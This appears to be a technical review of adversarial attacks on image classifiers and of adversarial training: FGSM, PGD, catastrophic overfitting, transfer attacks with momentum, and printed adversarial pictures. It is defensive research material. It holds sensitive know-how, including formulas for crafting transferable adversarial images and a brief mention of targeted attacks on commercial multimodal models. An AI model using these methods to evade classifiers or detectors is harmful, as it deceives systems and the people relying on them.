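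Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe this as a flaw in the objective. For a sufficiently flexible model, FGSM training has both a robust minimum, where the loss is low throughout the box, and what they call a degenerate minimum, where the loss is low at the FGSM image but high elsewhere. The objective depends only on the loss at the FGSM image, so it does not favour the robust minimum.

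### Label leaking on ImageNet

The first large experiment showed an odd version of this failure, in which the network did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM, using batches of 16 attacked and 16 unaltered pictures. On 50,000 other pictures, the network correctly labelled 76.6% when they were unaltered and 88.7% after an FGSM attack with a budget of eight grey levels, so the attack must have turned at least 6,050 wrong answers into right ones.

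According to "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", FGSM perturbations contain information about the correct label because the attack uses that label to compute them. A single gradient step is predictable enough for the network to learn to read the label from the perturbation. The paper calls this effect label leaking.

To test the explanation, they replaced FGSM with a single step towards the class the network considered least likely, which does not require the correct label. The anomaly then disappeared, with accuracy at 77.3% on unaltered pictures and 73.4% on attacked ones. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

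The adversarially trained network was still vulnerable to iterative attacks after the leak was removed. When the least-likely-class attack took many small steps instead of one, the network's accuracy at a perturbation size of eight grey levels was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 26.4%.

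Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing with one-step attacks that use the correct label. They saw no leak with iterative attacks, so their results give no reason to stop using the correct label there. The clearest sign of a leak is higher accuracy on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, since a working attack cannot help the classifier.

### Gradient masking and R+FGSM

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on examples from the one-step least-likely-class attack. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to resist perturbations or had caused the one-step attack to produce weak ones.

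On 1,000 test pictures, the loss after one step on a standard Inception v3 averaged 19% of the loss an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it averaged 7%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 for the standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but they had become a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the box. This is gradient masking, in which gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples remain nearby.

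At a budget of 16/256, one-step adversarial images made with the trained network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while those transferred from an undefended Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so the higher error rate from transferred images was independent evidence that the white-box attack was failing.

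Pictures made with the masked gradients were also less effective against other models. A standard Inception v3 misclassified 36.4% of the pictures made on the trained network, compared with 43.8% of those made on Inception v4. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had weakened the attack itself. The attack still had some effect, because a standard Inception v3 misclassifies only about 22% of unaltered pictures.

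The R+FGSM attack avoids much of the problem by taking a small random step out of the sharply curved region around the original image before computing its gradient. At the same total perturbation budget, it clearly outperformed FGSM on networks both with and without adversarial training.

R+FGSM also beat FGSM on ordinary networks, so a tester cannot diagnose gradient masking from that comparison alone. The transfer result is stronger evidence because it shows that images that fool the model exist within the perturbation budget, but a one-step attack using the model's own gradients fails to find them.

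Tramèr and colleagues also proposed a remedy, ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images generated on other, fixed models to the training data, so the model being trained cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. Their best network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to its weights. This is evidence that the method helps against transferred attacks, but it does not show that the method resists an attacker who has the weights.

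### Training on iterative attacks

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation instead. In 2017 they reported 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Three years later, the tuned ODI attack lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by only about two points.

In a 2018 experiment, Chang and colleagues trained the same small networks with FGSM, with iterative attacks, and with e2SAD, their two-step method, which takes less computation than iterative training. The table gives the networks' accuracy under white-box attack on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN).

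| Dataset and attack | FGSM training | Iterative training | e2SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 steps | 8.56% | 93.36% | 86.87% |
| MNIST, 30 steps | 8.20% | 93.25% | 86.33% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 78.42% | 42.89% | 78.81% |
| SVHN, 10 steps | 4.55% | 32.28% | 33.28% |
| SVHN, 20 steps | 4.02% | 31.65% | 40.20% |
| SVHN, 30 steps | 3.85% | 31.46% | 38.68% |

On SVHN, the FGSM-trained network appears far more robust than the iteratively trained one when tested only with FGSM, but it is less robust against iterative attacks.

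After an FGSM step to a picture x', e2SAD looks for a nearby picture z with very different class probabilities. With f for a picture's class probabilities and H for the cross-entropy between two sets of them, this second step is:

x'' = x' + ε₂ · sign(∇_z H(f(x'), f(z))), with the gradient taken at z = x'

Training then minimises:

0.6 L(x) + 0.4 L(x') + λ H(f(x'), f(x''))

The first two terms alone would allow the output to change sharply around the FGSM image, which the last term is meant to prevent. λ is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.3 for SVHN. If the code follows the published formula exactly, the second step leaves the image unchanged, as explained earlier, and the last term only rewards confident predictions at x'.

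On MNIST, e2SAD recovered most of the robustness that FGSM training lacked, with two attack gradients per update instead of 30. It remained about seven points behind iterative training.

On SVHN, e2SAD looks better than iterative training, but its accuracy rose from 33.28% to 40.20% when the attack used 20 steps instead of 10. The extra steps should not have helped the defender. The test divided the same total distance into shorter steps, so a pixel that moved the wrong way could not make up the lost distance. The rise suggests that the gradients were a poor guide for the attack, and a test with longer steps and restarts might remove the apparent advantage. Both networks had only two or three convolutional layers, and there was no later evaluation of the kind that Mądry's network withstood.

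### Random starts and the larger budget

In 2020 *Fast is better than free* revived one-step training by starting each FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget ε. The step was 1.25ε long, and the code clipped the result back to the budget. Away from the limits of the pixel range, about 62.5% of pixel values change by the full ε, and the rest change by between 0.25ε and ε. This variation makes it harder for the model to rely on one fixed perturbation size.

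Random starts can raise robustness by more than seven percentage points when a model trains from scratch, according to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025). That made one-step training look like a substitute for PGD that needed less computation at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

The improvement disappeared at a larger perturbation limit. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, and all three runs collapsed. The final network's accuracy was 80.80% on unaltered images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under 10-step PGD (PGD-10).

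At its best point during training, the same method had scored 26.01% under PGD-10 and 12.63% under AutoAttack. Reporting only the best saved model's scores would therefore hide the collapse. GradAlign, an earlier remedy that penalises differences between gradients at nearby points, also ended at 0.00% under PGD-10 in this test, but scored 69.51% under FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting batch by batch

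Researchers call this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of it so far. In one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The model still resisted the FGSM attack it was training on, so nothing in the training loop indicated a problem.

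Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. With saves every 25 batches, the main drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

About 16% of the pictures that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median picture. In the healthy model, these pictures tended to have a smaller gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the others). Pictures lost their robustness in a similar order in a separate training run.

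A weak iterative test can miss this failure. In these records, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse began, although PGD-10 could easily fool the model. Three such steps can change each pixel by at most 6/255, so they cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 box from the original picture.

#### The drifting weights

Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss but destroys robustness. The evidence comes from comparing the current weights w with a running average w̄, updated after every batch as 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w. During the collapse in robustness, the model with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10.

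Pan then evaluated models along the straight line from w̄ to w, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on all 12 lines tested. On the lines that ended after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. No barrier in the training loss separated the robust weights from the collapsed ones, so minimising that loss did little to move the model back.

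This gives a geometric picture of the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, but it is less convincing as a full account of why the drift starts. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which with ten classes keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for a perfect fit. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, the path may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. At a total loss of 1.8, for example, a 7.5% change is 0.135, more than a third of the roughly 0.36 that training can still remove.

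The running average also necessarily lags behind a sudden change, because it replaces only about 5% of its old value over 100 batches. Its survival during a 75-batch collapse is therefore weak evidence that the drift averages out. Longer runs are more informative. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the average later collapsed too.

Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction. According to Pan, plain FGSM training violates this assumption, but the measurements come from plain FGSM runs. The experiment supports the claim that the training loss gives little warning, but random drift alone does not explain the collapse it recorded.

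The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its previous best. Pan combined this rule with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without the rule, while all four stayed robust with it, averaging 50.45%.

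The timing of the resets matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the first reset by an epoch. The averaged weights were already damaged by then, and AutoAttack accuracy ended at 7.94%. For plain FGSM training, the rule reached only 38.34%, about the same as the averaged weights achieved without it. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

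#### The hidden pattern

Zhao and colleagues explain the same failure by comparing it to a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. They develop the idea behind label leaking, arguing that FGSM perturbations from a collapsed model contain weak patterns specific to each class, which the model uses to recover the correct label.

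To test whether perturbation patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, researchers tracked the average perturbation for each class and added a term to the training loss that discourages perturbations from resembling it. On ResNet-18 at 16/255, random-start training ended with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 with this term and 0.00% without it. This makes it plausible that shared patterns play a role, but many other regularisers also prevent collapse, so the result does not identify the cause.

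The visual evidence from Zhao and colleagues is mixed. Perturbations from the healthy model form separate groups for different classes, while those from the collapsed model overlap, even though a strong class trigger should make the groups easier to separate. Zhao and colleagues respond that the class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbation.

They also found that collapsed models contain unusually large weights. Their remedy sharply penalises any weight whose deviation exceeds roughly ten times the average weight size in its layer. In three runs at 16/255, this prevented collapse and gave 36.21% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. Ordinary penalties on large weights did not keep training stable, and the collapse returned when they clipped the outliers.

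Both accounts can be partly right, since a model could drift towards weights that detect a class pattern while the FGSM loss stays almost unchanged. The accounts differ more on where in the network the damage is. When Pan restored the parts of the network whose weights had changed most to their healthy values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is evidence against the damage being confined to a small component. But Pan replaced whole blocks of weights in a model trained at 8/255, whereas Zhao and colleagues penalised individual outliers at 16/255, so neither experiment settles the question for the other setting.

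### Changing the step during training

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame this failure on a fixed perturbation size. They tested a collapsed model with FGSM steps of many sizes and found that accuracy was high at some, such as 6/255, and very low at others, such as 2/255. The one-pixel example is similar, since the pictures at both ends are safe and the errors lie between them.

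They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2016, when networks trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget. They responded by drawing a new budget at random for each training image.

SORA adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. The training code already computes one gradient to make the attacked picture, and it can get a second gradient, at the attacked picture, with almost no extra work when it updates the weights. The cosine similarity between these two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, falls when the loss bends sharply. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

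The method uses a related measure of alignment, v, to choose the longest allowed step:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

When v is 1 or more, the code uses 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the full step applies when v is above about 0.68 and shortens as v falls below that. The code starts from a random point and draws a separate step size between zero and α* for each pixel value. It does not project the result back to the budget, so some training images can change by up to 3ε.

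On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step almost throughout. The adjustment mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. The table gives results for PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, at 8/255.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
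| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM uses stronger random noise before its gradient step, and AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the originals. Both had worked on common datasets but failed almost completely on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used published settings for the rival methods and also searched for better ones, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results elsewhere.

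The component tests suggest that adaptive step length matters more than random variation. The complete method scored 45.56% under PGD-10 on PathMNIST. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered the score only to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step length lowered it to 17.23%. Clamping the step lowered it to 34.08%, so part of the benefit seems to come from training with larger changes than the test budget allows.

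### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

One-step training is safer when it starts from a robust model. Zhao and Bagchi used FGSM to fine-tune an adversarially pre-trained Swin transformer, a type of image classifier, on new datasets, and found no catastrophic overfitting at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255. Averaged over the datasets, FGSM fine-tuning gave 0.39 percentage points less robustness than seven-step PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 points less at 8/255, and took about a quarter of the time.

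Experiments on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, also varied the perturbation budget and which layers were trained. When all layers were trained, overfitting began at a budget of 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM fine-tuning ended 10 points behind PGD in robust accuracy. When only the final classification layer was trained, FGSM fine-tuning remained stable up to 32/255.

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the weights keeps the model from reaching the degenerate minimum. The results fit this explanation, since the most restricted model tolerated the largest budget. Random starts and GradAlign gave no improvement at 8/255, which also suggests there was no collapse to prevent.

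The saving applies only to fine-tuning, and the model still needs robust pre-training first. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. Peak accuracy was measured under PGD-10 rather than AutoAttack, so small gaps between the methods may change under a stronger test.

### What PGD training buys

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 training methods under the same conditions. They trained small ResNets for 100 epochs at 8/255, without extra data, and ran each method three times. The table shows some of the results. Times are for CIFAR-10.

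| Training method | Time | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 69.17% | 37.28% | 39.50% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with random starts | 1,902 s | 77.66% | 43.09% | 49.00% | 21.42% |
| NuAT | 2,937 s | 80.98% | 50.10% | 52.63% | 14.41% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 80.68% | 49.99% | 50.47% | 26.64% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 85.35% | 44.33% | 59.11% | 21.44% |
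| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 82.36% | 50.49% | 57.62% | 26.90% |

NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images across a batch. LIET, another response to the problem first seen as label leaking, tries to remove label information from the training perturbations.

Pan and Yao averaged the weights and selected the saved model with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10, so plain FGSM training could have collapsed later in the run and still scored the 37.28% in the table.

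They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods clearly surpass PGD training without weight averaging, but the comparison is uneven because only the one-step methods use averaging. Averaging alone raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.16 points on CIFAR-10 and added about 1% to its training time. NuAT and LIET are about half a point behind PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, but use roughly 40% of the compute.

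This ranking depends on the attack. Under 50-step PGD, LIET scored 55.97% on CIFAR-10 and PGD training with averaged weights scored 54.17%, although LIET scored lower of the two under AutoAttack.

Matching PGD's robust accuracy can also lower accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). On CIFAR-100, LIET came within 0.26 points of PGD with averaged weights under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was about seven points lower. Pan's method with resets scored slightly higher than PGD under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and almost the same on CIFAR-10, where its average clean accuracy was about 79.7%, compared with 82.36% for PGD. A run took 1.05 hours, against about two for PGD training, so the method saves less time than LIET.

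PGD training is more dependable across datasets. NuAT, which nearly matched it on CIFAR-10, fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET reached 19.88% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 19.77% for PGD with averaged weights. An independent comparison would be useful, because the same researchers helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, and Pan's later work uses the benchmark's published baselines.

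For small networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best low-compute methods now match PGD training in robust accuracy, though usually with some loss of clean accuracy. PGD with averaged weights remains the safer default for a new dataset or a larger perturbation budget. A developer who chooses one-step training should run at least PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch and keep earlier weights, because robustness can collapse within one epoch and the training loss may not show it.

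## What a higher loss adds against other models and detectors

Once a classifier mislabels a picture, a higher loss matters only if the picture goes to a different model, if someone prints or compresses it, or if a detector screens it. A higher loss tends to help against other models, but many small steps can fit a picture so closely to one network that other networks classify it correctly. Printing and photographing stopped more iterative pictures than FGSM pictures from fooling the classifier. The effect of a higher loss on detectors depends on what they measure.

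### How much change a wrong label can survive

The case for a higher loss rests on a simple inequality, which Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove for any classifier. Let γ be the gap between a picture's highest logit and its second highest, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when someone alters the picture. The label can change only if:

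γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logit changes. To change the label, the gap between the leading logit and a rival must shrink by at least γ. The smallest such change lowers the leading logit by γ/2 and raises the rival by γ/2, which gives ‖Δ‖ = γ/√2.

In version B, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 picture from earlier, class 6 leads the correct class by 0.503. A logit change of size 0.36 could restore the correct label. If a second stage raised the lead to 5, the change would have to be at least 3.54. The proof only compares two sets of logits, so it also holds when the second set is another model's logits for the same picture.

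However, the inequality does not bound Δ. If the extra steps exploit quirks of one network, another network's logits may differ from the first's by more than the lead has grown. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Stopping at a chosen confidence

Li and colleagues, in *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics*, tested the effect of a larger lead directly. Their networks look at small grey patches of a photograph and decide whether someone has edited it, for example by smoothing or resizing. Their attack on an edited patch continues until the logit for the wrong label, "original", exceeds the correct one by more than a chosen amount c:

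z_wrong − z_correct > c

If the attack cannot reach that lead, it counts as a failure. With two classes, requiring a lead of c therefore sets a minimum true-label loss of log(1 + e^c), which is almost exactly c once c is above about 5.

The networks VGGnet and BSnet both detect smoothing. The table shows the results of testing BSnet on images made by running PGD on VGGnet. The typical change per pixel is a rough conversion from the published image-quality scores.

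| Required lead c | BSnet fooled | Typical change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 55.0% | 0.6 |
| 12.5 | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| 13 | 94.6% | 1.4 |

At c = 12, VGGnet already gives the wrong class a probability of 99.999%, so a probability score would barely distinguish the last three rows. The scale of c also depends on the network. Li and colleagues needed a lead of 100 to reach 83.6% on a third network when they used gradients from BSnet.

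The attack had no fixed budget, and the last column shows that a higher c also meant a larger change to the picture, by a factor of about 13 from the first row to the last. Some of the gain in transfer must come from these larger changes. One comparison at roughly equal image quality suggests that higher confidence also helps by itself. PGD with c = 13 fooled BSnet 94.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for an attack that randomly resizes its input at each step and has no confidence rule. But the two attacks differ in other ways, and a two-stage attack works inside a fixed box, where it has less room to raise confidence through larger changes.

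Higher confidence did not always improve transfer. On networks that detect resizing, one attack fooled the second network on 85.2% of patches at c = 80 but on only 80.4% at c = 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some patches moved so far that they crossed the second network's decision boundary twice and were classified correctly again. Transfer between another pair of networks never rose much above 20%, which they attribute to nearly vanished gradients.

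Pictures that barely cross the decision boundary transfer badly. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 networks on handwritten digits with the same design and data, varying only the random starting weights. They made 100,000 adversarial pictures close to one network's boundary and tried them on the other 100 networks. On average, a picture fooled 8% of those networks. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the average was 36%.

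Katzir and Elovici also made two versions of each adversarial picture, using source networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Among pictures that fooled at least one target, the two versions had the same result on a target only 27% of the time. They conclude that nobody can predict whether a given picture will transfer, and that transfer therefore poses little threat from attackers who cannot risk a failure, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport.

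That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The experiments used an attack that stays near the decision boundary, where a slight difference between two networks decides the outcome, and included no images misclassified by a large margin. Many attackers can also retry after a failure.

### Why small steps can transfer worse than one large step

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that iterative attacks usually transferred worse than FGSM, so loss on the source model is not all that matters for transfer. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16/255, using either one FGSM step or ten steps of the basic iterative method. On Inception v3, which supplied the gradients, the iterative attack succeeded on every picture and FGSM on 72.3%. When the same attacked pictures were tested on Inception v4, the success rates were 22.8% for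 the iterative attack and 28.2% for FGSM. Across four source networks and six targets for each, FGSM transferred better in 22 of 24 cases.

Newer target models give the same result. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared transfer attacks under common settings, with a ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. ViT and Swin are transformers, a different family of network from ResNet-50. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classification.

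| Model attacked | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Average of all 12 other models | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

The basic iterative method did worse than FGSM on all 12 other models. The success rates count every wrong label, including any on pictures the target would have mislabelled without an attack. That probably explains why three very different attacks all scored between 39.7% and 40.6% on an adversarially trained model.

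Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy with training. Just as a network that fits its training images too closely does badly on new ones, an adversarial image can overfit the model it was made on. FGSM underfits because it uses only one gradient. The iterative attack follows the loss closely and can end in a small region of misclassified images that exists only for the source network.

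Their best evidence comes from attacking several networks at once. When they averaged the logits of three networks and tested on a fourth, the basic iterative method had a higher success rate than FGSM every time, for example 72.1% against 45.7% on Inception v3. The extra steps helped because a region of high loss specific to one network no longer raised the average loss much. This is what the overfitting explanation predicts, and it shows that iteration itself does not cause poor transfer.

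Another, more mundane explanation for part of the gap is that FGSM changed the pictures more in total, although both attacks had the same budget. Dong's iterative attack started from the original picture and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reached the edge of its range only if all ten steps went the same way. A pixel with seven steps up and three down ended at 40% of the budget. FGSM moved nearly every pixel by the full budget.

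A two-stage attack starts from the FGSM picture, whose pixels are already at the edge of the allowed range, so it may keep more of FGSM's transfer than the basic iterative method does. But neither Dong's group nor Wang's tested that starting point, so a tester who needs transferable pictures should try both the FGSM picture and the second-stage picture on a separate model.

### How momentum helps

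Dong and colleagues reduced the overfitting by making each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their method keeps a running total g and steps along its sign:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. The method reduces to the basic iterative method at μ = 0. Setting μ = 1 transferred best and gives every past gradient equal weight. Auto-PGD instead applies momentum after taking the sign, by reusing part of the previous move.

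Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 1 and −2. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which returns it to its original value. With momentum (μ = 1), the running totals are 3, 2, 3 and 1, so the pixel moves up four times. The total stays positive because the later negative gradients are too small to cancel the first one.

Momentum raised the success rate of images made on Inception v3 against Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while their success rate against Inception v3 stayed at 100%. Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions with momentum. Dong and colleagues think this helps the attack leave the small pockets, but they acknowledge that steadier steps also produce a larger total change, as the one-pixel example shows. Their experiments do not separate the two causes.

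Dong's attack won both attack contests in a 2017 competition. It also weakened the case for ensemble adversarial training, a defence from Tramèr's group meant to resist transferred attacks. When crafted on six other networks, the attack fooled one network defended this way on 40.3% of images, compared with 18.7% for the basic iterative method.

Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from momentum, with transfer of 96.4% without it and 96.6% with it at their highest confidence. They suggest that their steps were so small that successive gradients already pointed in similar directions. They also used μ = 0.2, which discards four-fifths of the running total at each step, so their result is weak evidence about momentum at μ = 1.

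Later methods also use gradients around the current picture. One that Wang and colleagues tested, variance tuning, corrects each gradient using the average gradient in the neighbourhood. It fooled the 12 other models on an average of 48.8% of pictures, more than twice the rate of the basic iterative method. Both methods fooled the source model on 99.6% of pictures, so success there is almost useless for predicting transfer.

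### How many steps to take

In Dong's tests, transfer without momentum declined gradually as the steps increased from one to ten, while transfer with momentum stayed high. But *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that momentum attacks gain nothing from more steps, and that too many reduce transfer because old gradients accumulate.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) proposes adjusting the source model during the attack, which smooths the model's loss. The method beat PGD by 25.87% on average when PGD had 20 steps and by 41.45% when PGD had 40, so running more steps against a fixed source model did not make up for leaving it unadjusted.

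Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer need far more steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack on six commercial models that accept pictures and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. The early gain of 16 points is too large to be mostly noise, but with 100 picture pairs per model, the differences after 300 steps are not. A targeted attack probably takes longer to start overfitting because it has to reach one specific class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

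A second stage can also make a finished targeted attack transfer better, provided it does more than push the same loss higher on the same network. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes an existing adversarial image and averages along the way. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source, this raised targeted success on Inception v3 from 26.1% to 34.2%.

Most of the untargeted results above use a budget of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that this untargeted test can overestimate genuine transfer, and adds targeted tests at 16/255 and 4/255. The paper describes the 4/255 test as too harsh to serve as a standard, but a large drop between the tests would show how much a result depended on the easier conditions.

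The sensible way to choose the number of second-stage steps is to test the attack on a model whose gradients it doesn't use, and to stop when success on that model levels off. The source model's loss usually keeps rising after that point, so it doesn't show when to stop.

### Printed and photographed pictures

A camera changes a picture before the classifier receives it, so a printed attack has to survive changes the attacker did not compute. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 by printing adversarial pictures on an office printer and photographing them with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle. Software cropped each picture from the photograph and passed it to Inception v3, the same network used to compute the gradients.

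Each test used 102 pictures and measured the destruction rate. This is the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly again in the photograph, out of those it had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. One version of the test used randomly chosen pictures, and the other used only pictures on which the attack had already worked, with at least 80% confidence in the network's top prediction.

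| Budget (grey levels) | FGSM, random pictures | FGSM, confident errors | Basic iterative, random pictures | Basic iterative, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% |

FGSM images kept more of their effect when photographed, at every budget, and this reversed the ranking of the attacks. On randomly chosen images at a budget of 16, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36.3% under FGSM and 28.4% under the iterative attack. On the photographs, it was 36.4% under FGSM and 49.0% under the iterative attack. An iterative attack towards the least likely class lost the most effect, with accuracy rising from 1.0% on the files to 60.0% on the photographs.

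Selecting confident errors made FGSM pictures more durable but iterative pictures less durable, at all four budgets. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning combinations of exact pixel values that printing and photographing destroy. In the inequality, the lead γ is large, but the camera causes an even larger Δ.

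The selection also favoured FGSM. It fools the network confidently on fewer pictures, and those seem to be ones that are hard to classify anyway. At a budget of 16, the network correctly labelled 81.8% of photographs of the unaltered originals for the selected FGSM pictures, and 93.3% for the iterative ones. That difference is much too small to explain destruction rates of 5.1% for FGSM and 60.0% for the iterative attack, but it means FGSM's advantage in the table is exaggerated. The iterative pictures may also have contained less total change, for the same reason as in Dong's tests.

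A further test on 1,000 pictures applied one digital change at a time instead of using a camera. Changes to brightness and contrast gave destruction rates below 5% for both FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression gave higher rates, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. The FGSM pictures were again the most durable.

If someone will print, resize or compress a picture, a second stage that only raises the loss on the exact file can therefore make the attack less effective. The direct test would be to photograph the same picture before and after a second stage, which Kurakin's group did not do. They also did not account for the camera in their attacks, and they expected attacks that model it explicitly to do better.

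### Detectors

A detector tries to recognise an adversarial picture before anyone acts on its label. The simplest kind treats low confidence as suspicious, and a higher loss makes it less effective. Kalita and Singh tested this kind of detector at a budget of only 2/255. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.37, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier was therefore usually more confident about the attacked pictures than about the clean ones.

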